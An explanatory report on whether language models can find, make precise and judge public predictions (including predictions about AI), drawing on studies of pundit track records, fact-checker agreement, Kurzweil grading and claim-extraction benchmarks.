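# Can language models reliably find and judge public predictions, including predictions about AI?

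## How does a public statement become part of a track record?

A track record is a summary of how a person's or an organisation's predictions turned out. Most public figures don't have one. Columnists, politicians, economists and company leaders make predictions in print and on podcasts every day, but hardly anyone checks them, because that means finding the old statement, working out what it meant and searching for what happened. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt all of that work cheaply. This has revived the older idea of scoring people's public predictions, whether or not they agreed to take part.

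Predictions about AI are obvious ones to check because a great deal of money and policy depends on them, but they are hard to judge reliably. Their terms are loose, the company concerned often holds the evidence, and the model judging them may be that company's own product.

A public statement becomes an entry in a track record in five steps. Someone collects the statement, picks out the prediction in it (extraction), rewrites it to make its event, measure, scope and deadline explicit (specification), decides whether it came true (resolution) and turns the verdict into a score. In an invented example, a newspaper columnist, Ruth Calder, tells a local podcast in March 2025 that "the harbour tram will be running by Christmas". On 19 December the city opens four of the line's nine stops. The other five open in February.

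### The tram, step by step

Somebody has to find the podcast, transcribe it, and store the words with the date and the speaker's name. Mistakes here tend to go unnoticed. If the transcription software confuses two voices, Calder's prediction is recorded as the host's. If Calder has deleted a column that turned out to be wrong, the record makes her look more accurate than she was. A collector who works from memory will gather the famous blunders and miss the dull predictions that came true.

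Random sampling helps with that last problem. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, graded American columnists, politicians and broadcasters on their forecasts around the 2008 election. The five Hamilton College students who wrote it drew 20 columns at random for each columnist. Television guests made fewer predictions, so the students read every appearance on the Sunday political shows, and sampled only when a guest had more than 20. Collections can now be much larger. MissedTakes (2026), a website that grades predictions about American football and elections, reported a total of 10,079 articles, podcast episodes and broadcast segments on 15 October 2026, up 180 in a day.

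The next step is to extract the predictions. In the same episode, Calder remarks that the city has already spent £400 million on the line, and the mayor, another guest, says, "We will open it by Christmas." Calder's remark about the money is a claim of present fact, which can already be checked. The mayor's statement is a promise, a statement of what the speaker or the speaker's organisation will do. Calder's statement about the tram is a prediction, a statement about the future that later events can show to be right or wrong. A promise can also turn out right or wrong, but the mayor has some control over the result, so a late tram reflects on the mayor's competence or good faith, and on Calder only as a forecaster. A single score that mixed the two would be hard to interpret.

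Fact-checking researchers also separate predictions from other kinds of statement. For *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), a team working with a fact-checking organisation sorted sentences into seven categories, separating predictions from personal experience, quantities in the past or present, and current laws. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) also treats prediction as its own class. Promises have their own datasets, which label them as fulfilled, partially fulfilled or broken, according to *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026).

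Precision and recall measure how well extraction went. Precision is the share of extracted items that are real predictions, and recall is the share of real predictions that the extractor found. Suppose a month of the podcast contains 40 real predictions, and a model returns 50 items, of which 30 are real. Its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. Raising one often lowers the other, because a model that keeps anything about the future will find nearly every prediction but also many jokes and hypotheticals. Donaldson and colleagues, who searched with a list of predictive words, removed "would" after finding that speakers mostly used it for hypotheticals. Low precision credits people with predictions they never made, while low recall does harm when the missed predictions differ from the rest, for instance because the speaker phrased the cautious ones less plainly.

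Calder's sentence still needs to be made more specific. "Running" could mean carrying passengers or making test runs, and it could apply to the whole line or to any part of it. Calder is wrong if the question is whether passengers can ride between all nine stops on or before 25 December 2025, but right if it is whether they can ride between at least two.

A forecasting question passes the clairvoyance test if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means. Professionals also write questions that fail it. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues faced disputes over what counts as a "formally declared nuclear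 power", so they recoded contested outcomes to see how much the accuracy scores changed.

Casual speech is even less precise. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. Some statements can't be made precise enough to check. For example, the Hamilton students found no way to measure the columnist Maureen Dowd's forecast that "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary".

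At the resolution step, a resolver, who may be a person, a group or a model, looks at what happened and gives a verdict. This differs from forecasting: a forecaster in March 2025 estimates the probability that the tram will open in time, while a resolver in January 2026 reads the news and compares it with the wording of the question. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. That is only indirect evidence about how well they resolve questions, and even weaker evidence about how well they resolve loose remarks, because traditional forecasting questions come with written criteria. A resolver can know all the facts about the tram and still misjudge whether it counts as "running". It can also miss relevant facts, for example by finding an article about the opening ceremony but not the one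 about the five closed stops.

When a prediction has no good verdict, the resolver can declare it unresolvable and not count it (annulment), or pass it from the model to a human judge (escalation). In the tram's case, Calder can fairly say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The 2014 article by Tetlock and colleagues lists both as classic defences among forecasters in trouble.

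The last step is to score the prediction. If the speaker gave a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Calder had said 90%, her score would be (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on the lenient version of the question ("any two" stops) and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on the strict one ("all nine stops").

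Most public predictions carry no number, so scorekeepers use cruder methods. Donaldson and colleagues added a point for each correct prediction, subtracted one for each wrong one and gave nothing for a hedge, then divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. The economist and columnist Paul Krugman had 15 right, one wrong and one hedged, for a score of (15 − 1)/17 × 10, or 8.2, the highest of anyone. The formula ignores difficulty, and they conceded that several high scorers had made "easy" predictions. One remedy is to score a naive guess on the same question for comparison, such as that the favourite will win or that last season will repeat. In MissedTakes' *How Accurate Are NFL Experts' Predictions?*, the average graded prediction got 61.9 points out of 100, 17.6 more than the naive guess.

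### Measuring agreement between judges

To test a resolver, researchers compare its verdicts with reference answers, the verdicts they treat as correct. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the two match. That share can mislead when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose two judges each decide whether the same 100 predictions came true:

| | Judge B: came true | Judge B: did not | Total |
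|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: came true | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Judge A: did not | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 verdicts. But a judge who never looked anything up and always answered "did not" would agree with Judge B on 85. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave the two verdicts in the same proportions as before, but at random. Here both would pick "came true" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both would pick "did not" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so chance agreement is 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The judge who always answers "did not" gets a kappa of 0. If half the predictions had come true, and the judges had still agreed on 90 with their disagreements evenly split, chance agreement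 would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains kappa as the agreement the judges achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa also works with more than two verdicts, so annulment can have its own row and column. In Cohen's first example, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, two clinical psychologists sorted people into three diagnoses.

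### Track records made by hand

Modern interest in scoring experts owes most to Tetlock, who published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005 after almost 20 years of work. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. (Donaldson and colleagues count 82,361. Each question had three possible outcomes, so the gap probably comes mostly from counting one prediction per question or three.) As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts spread ten points across three outcomes that the researchers had fixed in advance, for example GDP growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. This meant that nobody had to extract the predictions or make them specific afterwards. The experts would not have cooperated without the anonymity they were promised.

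The study reported in the book found that specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on questions such as changes of leader and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues reject the common summary of the book, that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

The Hamilton students had a harder task than Tetlock because they graded named people on remarks those people had made unprompted. Two analysts separately coded each person's predictions, then met to agree on a final list and discard any predictions they could not test. Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study* reports that only nine of the 26 people, who made 472 predictions in total, did better than a coin flip.

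Even nine may be too high. The students calculated the probability of getting exactly the observed number of predictions right by chance, but the usual test uses the probability of getting that number or more. They called their method conservative, but it gives smaller p-values, which makes the test easier to pass. For Dowd, who got nine of 11 right, the p-value is 0.027 by their method and 0.033 by the usual one. The difference doesn't change her result, but it could change a closer one. Some samples were also tiny, such as the six predictions for the columnist Kathleen Parker. Hand counting can also introduce errors. The write-up credits the columnist David Brooks with 29 predictions in the text but 19 in the summary beside it.

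Metaculus, a website where users put probabilities on future events, has used volunteers to track public figures' predictions. It first listed a collection of Elon Musk's predictions alongside its community's forecasts, then extended the idea to other people in *Public Figure Predictions*. Each entry has a quotation and a link to its source, and users can attach a forecasting question, ideally one that resolves on exactly the terms of the original statement. The Metaculus community routinely writes and resolves such questions, but it can do so here only for statements that someone has submitted. The page covers "predictions and promises" together. Its examples in Metaculus' *[Updated] Public Figure Predictions* are Joe Biden's stated plan to run for re-election, which was his own decision, and Musk's forecast that a SpaceX rocket would carry passengers around the moon in 2023, which is also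 a promise because Musk runs SpaceX.

### Forethought's proposal for reliability tracking

*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, describes five technologies that might help people work out what to trust. One of them, "reliability tracking", is a browser widget that would automatically rate public figures on their past statements and attach a warning to the unreliable ones. Forethought complains that pundits who make bold, wrong predictions simply make new ones, and that company leaders can exaggerate what AI can do because the hype will have faded before anyone holds them to account.

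The pipeline has four stages. The system compiles a database of a person's public statements. It then samples and dates specific claims, and classifies them as factual claims, predictions or promises. A language model scores factual claims on whether they agree with primary sources, predictions on whether they came true, and promises on whether the speaker kept them in good time. The system then combines the scores into a rating for each type and shows users how it reached each rating. Calder and the mayor would therefore be rated under different types.

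Specification has no separate stage. Forethought recognises that vague claims are very common, and its best guess is to take a weighted average across the plausible interpretations. If the model put 70% of the weight on the whole-line reading of Calder's sentence and 30% on the any-part reading, she would score 0.3. This sensibly avoids an arbitrary choice between readings, but the model still has to list and weigh them, and a reader who disputes the 0.3 will be disputing those weights.

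Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost somewhere between cents and hundreds of dollars. It says one claim might take thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and a meaningful record might need between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. The estimate roughly fits Forethought's price of one to ten cents per 1,000 tokens from a high-quality model. At 3,000 tokens each, 300 claims would cost $9 to $90, and far less with a cheap model. Ten thousand claims would cost $300 to $3,000, and Forethought suggests sampling when the numbers get large. Since many readers can share one assessment, money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

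Forethought judges the technology "more-or-less feasible today" and notes that early prototypes exist. It expects errors but thinks they could "very likely" be made small enough to leave a meaningful signal. It sees social problems as the bigger difficulty and makes brief suggestions about gaming and lawsuits.

Football partly supports this optimism. By October 2026 MissedTakes had 11,180 graded predictions from 851 pundits. But football has fixtures, final scores and official award lists, so resolving its predictions avoids most of the trouble that the tram caused. Predictions about AI have no such records. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) held 12 AI predictions in August 2026, of which five had settled and one had come true. A forum post, *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, proposes a much larger tracker that would scrape interviews,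 posts and podcasts to cover people who never joined a forecasting site. The poster had tried to build one with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found it too difficult for one sitting. This is weak evidence, since a weekend might have been enough. Forethought gives no error rate for any stage of its pipeline. It recommends starting by automating the assessment of individual statements, then improving the method until engaged readers find it highly reliable.

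## How often do human judges agree with each other?

Researchers usually test a model against people's verdicts, and people can disagree. Suppose three people grade Ruth Calder's tram prediction. Two call it wrong because they require all nine stops, and one calls it right because some trams were running. Whether a model that answers "right" passes then depends on whose verdict the researcher used. One such case does little harm, but if judges split on a third of all predictions, no model can agree with all of them, and a high score against one judge may only mean that the model has the same grading habits as that judge.

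Most of the evidence on how often judges disagree comes from fact-checking, where professionals rate claims about the past and present. Fewer people have studied judges of predictions, but several graders have scored the same futurists and reached very different totals.

### Three fact-checkers, the same articles

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They rated each article true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.38.

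Any two of these fact-checkers, picked at random, would agree on about 63% of the articles (all of the 49.3%, plus a third of the 42.0%). A model as good as a fourth member of the panel would therefore also agree with any one of them about 63% of the time. A researcher who treated that one person's ratings as the truth would report that the model got more than a third of the articles wrong.

The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy on a numerical scale. The average correlation between their scores was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. It was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69). Four professional journalists who checked the same articles had a similar average correlation of 0.67, so the choice of fact-checkers probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The articles were harder to judge than most, because Facebook's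 sample favoured ones that its models rated as likely to be misleading. Fact-checkers would probably disagree less on ordinary news.

### Comparing fact-checking organisations

Comparing ratings that fact-checking organisations have already published takes less work than collecting new ones. But the organisations choose their own claims and use their own scales, so the researcher has to decide which articles concern the same claim and which ratings mean the same thing.

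*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compares PolitiFact, whose six ratings run from True to Pants on Fire, with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which awards up to four Pinocchios. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2017), which covered a preliminary version, PolitiFact published 1,135 checks on presidential and vice-presidential candidates between January 2014 and the November 2016 election, and the Fact Checker published 240. Only 71 overlapped, though other parts of the draft put the number at 65 or 70. Cohen's kappa on the claims both had checked was 0.52, which is much lower than social scientists accept when they code data, according to the working paper's abstract (reproduced in Marginal Revolution, 2017). The published article adds that the two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on claims in the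 range of Half True or Mostly False.

The draft attracted some attention because it said that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings". Poynter checked the tables and found no claim that the two organisations had rated at opposite ends of the scale, or even one step short of that. Lim had converted both sets of ratings to a five-point scale and then split it in two, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. PolitiFact rated four of the 14 statements Mostly False where the Post gave Two Pinocchios, and three Half True where the Post gave Three Pinocchios.

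Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two organisations during Donald Trump's first presidency. They searched the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading claims for the 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4% of them. The percentage depends heavily on whose list is the denominator, so this doesn't necessarily show more overlap than Lim found. The Post was trying to log every false thing Trump said, so it caught most of what PolitiFact picked, but the roughly 400 matches make up only about 1% of the Post's list. Likewise, Lim's 71 shared claims were 30% of the Fact Checker's output and 6% of PolitiFact's.

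PolitiFact and the Washington Post agreed moderately in their ratings, with a correlation of 0.451 across the 109 statements that both rated. Most mismatches were by one category, and only six were by two. Statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire nearly always got the harshest Pinocchio ratings from the Post, but those it rated Half True were spread almost randomly across the Pinocchio scale. For example, when Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave him four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State.

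Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on the basic question of whether a statement was true or false. Part of their evidence is that the Post's database included only one of the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. This is weak evidence because the database left out true statements, so a statement's absence could mean either that the Post had found it true or that the Post had never checked it. Two smaller checks are more convincing. In a sample of 100 PolitiFact statements, Snopes had also checked eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of them was true. The four researchers then checked ten statements themselves, without consulting published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight and split three to one on the other two, where the dissenter thought the statement was false but found the evidence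 too ambiguous to say so.

### Why the results differ

The highest agreement on record is for campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from 65 advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 elections, and reports that fact-checking organisations agreed on 95% to 100% of them, depending on the pair and the year. Michelle Amazeen, the communication scholar who studied the advertisements, counted every grade of inaccuracy as the same verdict because, she told Poynter, the scales of PolitiFact and the Fact Checker didn't correspond.

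Merging the grades makes the question easier, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they already doubt. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found that only 10.95% of PolitiFact's articles gave a rating of True or Mostly True. Two organisations that each rejected 89% of claims at random would agree on about 80%. At those rates, 98% agreement still gives a kappa of about 0.9, so the advertisement result doesn't look like chance. But it measures only agreement on whether anything was wrong with a claim, and a scorekeeper usually needs to know more than that.

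Agreement also depends on which claims are compared. The overlap between two organisations contains only claims that both thought worth checking and felt able to settle. The panel that rated Facebook's articles did not choose them, which may be one reason its members agreed less often.

Then there is the matching. Lee and colleagues had software pair articles from Snopes and PolitiFact by the similarity of their wording, and found a PolitiFact match for 749 of Snopes' 11,639 claims. The two ratings were identical in 521 cases, or 69.6%, and merging the scale into real and fake only raised this to 74.2%. They then read the 228 pairs that differed and sorted them by cause:

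| Why the ratings differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as Miscaptioned or Scam | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One organisation checked earlier, with less evidence | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The researchers' main result is one contradiction among 749 matched pairs of claims. Some of the other 227 disagreements are indeed not real conflicts. For example, the software paired the claim that five people died in the 2021 Capitol riot, which Snopes rated True, with the claim that only one did, which PolitiFact rated False. Both verdicts can be right. But matching errors can also create false agreements. Two different claims that were both rated False would count as an agreement, and the researchers looked for the causes only of the disagreements.

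The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise False, because salaries hadn't changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, because the budgets for their offices had gone up. Both had the facts right but differed over how much the claim covered. The single contradiction was also about what a claim covered. The politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship, and the organisations disagreed about whether he had meant only immigrants.

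### Five sets of grades for Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made a long list of predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and later graded them himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 89 of 108 as "entirely correct" and another 13 as essentially correct. His business partner Peter Diamandis publicised a broader tally of 147 predictions, in which 115 were rated correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

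For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited volunteers online to judge Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, which he divided into 172 statements, according to his companion post on the method. Eighteen people signed up and nine returned grades, one of them for all 172 statements. Each received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked from 1 (true) to 5 (false), which produced 531 verdicts. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the statements separately. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu published another assessment, using the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited in support of the high score.

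| Who graded | Predictions | Right, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, on his predictions for 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, on the broader list | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% of verdicts |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% of verdicts |
| Luu | 59 | 7% |

Kurzweil had an interest in the result, but that doesn't explain why the outsiders' assessments differed. Some of the difference comes from the lists of predictions and some from how the predictions were counted. For example, Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the comments on the results, one of the volunteers recalled marking the first half false and the second half true, and asked why they were separate predictions. Kurzweil gets one out of two if the halves are counted separately, but zero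 out of one if they are counted together.

Vague wording was another problem. Kurzweil often used terms such as "routinely" and "most", and Armstrong told the volunteers to decide for themselves what these would have meant to a reader in 1999, without giving Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Nine people could follow that instruction and each set a different threshold. Luu's grading also depended on a threshold. Kurzweil had predicted telephones that would translate between languages by the early 2000s, and Luu marked this wrong because the technology was "basically hopeless" in 2010. A grader who only checked whether such telephones existed might have marked it right.

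The gap between the two groups of volunteers, 42% against 30%, is harder to interpret. The Youtopia group could choose which statements to grade, and their instructions left out the rule to grade each statement without regard to its neighbours. They gave only 33 second opinions on 171 statements, which is little data for estimating how often they agreed with each other.

Seven years later Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, which covered 105 statements. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took 12% of the predictions to be true, while Luu counted about 3% from the same data. The 12% is the share of all individual verdicts that were "true". Luu averaged the verdicts on each statement and found that only three averages rounded to "true". The two methods would have given the same figure if the volunteers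 had agreed on every statement. On many statements, however, only some judges chose "true", and a few dissenters are enough to keep the average from rounding to "true".

Luu also objects to the 12% because volunteers could skip statements, so some statements counted for more than others. The objection is stronger against the 2009 exercise, which had fewer judges and patchier coverage.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

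Karnofsky's interest in Kurzweil was part of a larger question, whether people can say anything useful about the distant future. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the nonfiction predictions of the novelists Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. In about eight weeks, Arb gathered 475 files, around a third of the three writers' nonfiction, found predictions in them using pattern-matching software and reading, and paid contractors to score hundreds of them. Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein got closer to 35%. A language model has since repeated part of this work.

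The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on. Even Karnofsky and Arb disagreed on these ratings. Arb moved one prediction from 4 to 3 while writing, though he thought it more impressive than any that stayed at 4. One change like that matters because the strictest category was small, with only one wrong prediction by Asimov.

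Luu disputes how the scores were calculated. Arb sorted predictions into unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous predictions and count near misses as wrong. For a writer with ten predictions right, ten wrong and five near misses, Karnofsky's method gives 50% and Luu's gives 40%.

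Luu also thinks some of the "unambiguously right" entries aren't predictions. One said something "may well" happen, which Luu considers impossible to get wrong. Another was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. So part of the disagreement is about which statements count as predictions, and it would remain even if both sides agreed on what happened later.

The choice of standard can matter more than the choice of judge. Luu graded nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004 and gave him 4.5 out of nine as written. If Yegge got credit for being roughly right about the direction of things, Luu would have given him between seven and eight. That is one judge grading one list, and the score moves from 50% to more than 75%. By contrast, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, and the tally is easy to check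 because he tries to word each bet so that settling it will be trivial. (Written terms don't always prevent arguments, as disputed prediction markets show.)

### What a fair test of a model needs

A fair test needs at least three people to grade the same predictions, using the same written questions, without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's. Published verdicts often aren't independent in this way. PolitiFact's check of a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine cited an article Snopes had published three days earlier, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between judges who had worked separately. Judges can still meet afterwards to settle on a reference answer, but the researcher should record their separate verdicts first, because discussion removes the disagreement that the test needs to measure.

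The researcher should then report how often the judges agreed, along with a kappa and the number of times each judge gave each verdict, because the model's score is meaningful only when compared with human agreement. Two of Allen's fact-checkers agreed 63% of the time on average, so that would be the benchmark for a model. In a sample of 207 articles, chance alone can move a score like that by about seven points in either direction, so a model scoring 60% or 66% would be indistinguishable from a human fact-checker.

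Comparing the model with the majority verdict is also reasonable, but it can easily favor the human judges. On average, each of Allen's fact-checkers would match the majority on about 77% of the articles, partly because their own vote counted toward it. The model has no vote, so a fair comparison would leave each fact-checker out of the majority they are measured against.

Predictions on which the judges split should stay in the test, with their own score, because leaving them out can make a method look more accurate than it is. Allen and colleagues also had politically balanced groups of 26 ordinary Americans rate the articles from the headline and opening lines alone, then used the average rating to sort the articles into true and not true. This was right 82.6% of the time on a set of only articles on which the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74.2% of the time on a set of only articles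 on which they had split. The fact-checkers had split on about half of the 207 articles, so the crowd would have been right roughly 78% of the time on the full set. Dropping the split articles would have raised its score by about four points.

It also helps if judges write down how they interpreted the prediction. Their notes can show whether they disagree about the facts, such as when the remaining stops opened, or about the wording, such as what "running" means. Factual disagreements call for better evidence, but disagreements about wording call for a clearer question. Arb offered $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that it changed after a reader's complaint, which is a cheap way to catch factual mistakes. A bounty helps much less with disagreements about wording, because someone must first decide whether a near miss counts as a mistake.

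## Can language models find predictions and state them exactly?

Language models find most of the predictions that human readers find, at least when the speaker states them plainly. They miss more of the vague ones, and when they rewrite a prediction to make it exact, they sometimes change its meaning. Few people have tested models on predictions directly, so much of the evidence comes from related work on factual claims, company promises and financial filings.

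### One article by Asimov

The most direct test repeats part of Arb Research's study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* (2025), Jonny Spicer, who worked at the forecasting-tools organisation Sage, tested whether a model could do the reading and scoring. Spicer didn't try to automate collecting the texts, which had taken Arb five of its eight weeks. The test used a single article that Asimov had written for the Toronto Star, after an earlier attempt with a New York Times article kept setting off OpenAI's content filter.

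The model was prompted for predictions related to technology, to match Arb's list. It then put each in one of Arb's three categories, which are worth two, one and zero points.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Predictions on Arb's list | 14 |
| Predictions on the model's list | 15 |
| Arb predictions that the model also found | 10 |
| Of those 10, predictions with the same score | 7 |
| Arb predictions that the model missed | 4 |
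| Model predictions with no match on Arb's list | 0 |

If Arb's list is the reference answer, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions (71% recall), and everything it found was on the list (100% precision). It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did, which is half of Arb's list.

The sample is so small that ten out of 14 is compatible with a true recall of about 45% to 88%, and seven out of ten with a true agreement rate of about 40% to 89%. The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer adjusted the prompt a few times to bring them closer, so the seven matching scores are partly a result of that tuning. He expected to reach about 90% agreement with more examples, but a prompt tuned that way would copy Arb's grading habits, including the ones that Luu disputes. Spicer also used another model call to decide which predictions matched, and the table comes from one run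 that he thought representative.

Other runs gave different lists. GPT-4o, the first model Spicer tried, returned between 6 and 17 predictions from the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 returned between 12 and 17. Both models are old and newer ones may be more consistent, but anyone building a track record should still run the extraction several times to see which predictions recur.

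The four misses may be due more to the instructions than to the model's reading. Two were about birth rates and policies to lower them, and Spicer guessed that the model had ruled them out as unrelated to technology. The other two were a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", which the model had probably merged into its other space predictions. It also split one of Arb's vaguer predictions into several specific ones, which is how 15 of its predictions could match only ten of Arb's. Spicer's biggest doubt was whether these results would carry over to texts whose predictions are implicit.

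### Spotting a sentence about the future

Work on extracting factual claims is much larger in scale. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system built to help check long chatbot answers. Claimify splits an answer into sentences and gives the model each sentence with some of the surrounding text. The model drops sentences with nothing to verify and trims the unverifiable parts from the rest. It then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on what each remaining sentence means, and discards the sentence if they wouldn't. Finally, it breaks the remaining text into separate claims that make sense alone.

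Three people labelled 6,490 sentences from 396 chatbot answers to provide the reference answers. Their agreement, on a measure that reads much like kappa, rose from 0.44 in a first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. On this test Claimify picked out the sentences that contain a factual claim better than its rivals:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| VeriScore | 98.2% | 67.8% |
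| DnD | 63.5% | 99.6% |

About 63% of the sentences contained a claim, so a program that kept every sentence would have had a precision of about 63%, and DnD did almost that. All three methods ran on GPT-4o.

Claimify would be poor at finding predictions because its designers wanted to exclude speculation. It threw out a sentence saying that a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation", because "could" signals a possibility and not a checkable fact. From a sentence about threatened organisms, it kept the threats and cut the warning that the organisms might not survive much longer. The human labellers had similar instructions. Its 93% result is good evidence that a model can follow a written definition of what to extract, but a prediction tracker needs a different definition, and models may do worse with it.

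A standard dataset from financial research comes closer. It sorts sentences from 10-Ks, the annual reports that American companies file, into three groups: not forward-looking, forward-looking but vague, and forward-looking and specific. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, tested three systems on 1,000 of these sentences. One was FinBERT, a small language model that Huang and Yang had earlier helped to train on labelled examples of this task. The others, Jev and GPT-6 Luna, got only written instructions and returned a probability for each group.

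| System | Accuracy | Recall on vague forward-looking sentences |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT, trained for the task | 92% | 91% |
| Jev | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 53% |

Jev and Luna did relatively well on specific statements but fell behind on vague ones, which are what pundits mostly produce. The recall figures may exaggerate the problem, since a model that labeled a vague statement "specific" would lose a point even though it had recognized that the sentence was about the future. FinBERT also had the advantage of learning from examples that showed where the annotators drew the line. Jev and Luna are fast and cost roughly two to five cents per 1,000 sentences, and a stronger model might do better. Using a cheap model to filter the transcripts before an expensive one reads what is left would save money, but Luna's 53% recall suggests that this could lose many vague predictions.

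Test sets can also make the task look easier than it is. For *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025), researchers built a set of 19,540 Wikipedia sentences, of which 9,540 concern the future. An older classifier selected those 9,540 because it was confident about them, so sentences with less obvious predictions were unlikely to be included.

An extractor's precision also depends on the share of test sentences that are predictions. Suppose an extractor catches 90% of real predictions and wrongly keeps 10% of other sentences. If three-quarters of the test sentences are predictions, its precision is 0.675/(0.675 + 0.025), or 96%. On an ordinary podcast, where perhaps one sentence in 20 is a prediction, its precision would be 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, so about two-thirds of the sentences it kept would not be predictions.

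### Promises and plans

Researchers have studied promises more than predictions. In Chen, Seki and colleagues' *SemEval-2025 Task 6* (2025), also called PromiseEval, teams competed to find promises in companies' environmental and social reports in five languages. They also had to judge whether the report gave evidence for each promise, how clearly the evidence supported it, and when to check whether the company had kept it.

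On the English reports, the best score for finding promises was 0.82 out of 1, but the best for identifying when to check them was only 0.58. The organisers report that annotators agreed more on what was a promise than on clarity or timing. Predictions also need a deadline before anyone can resolve them. The best overall English entry, which used GPT-4o, scored 0.678, compared with 0.677 for the organisers' baseline.

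Chen and colleagues give precision and recall only for the Chinese reports. The team that was best at finding promises in them used a group of small trained language models and had 79% precision but only 50% recall. The Chinese test was closer to real use than the others because annotators labelled every page. In the other languages, annotators focused on sections where promises were likely, and about three-quarters of the English samples contained one.

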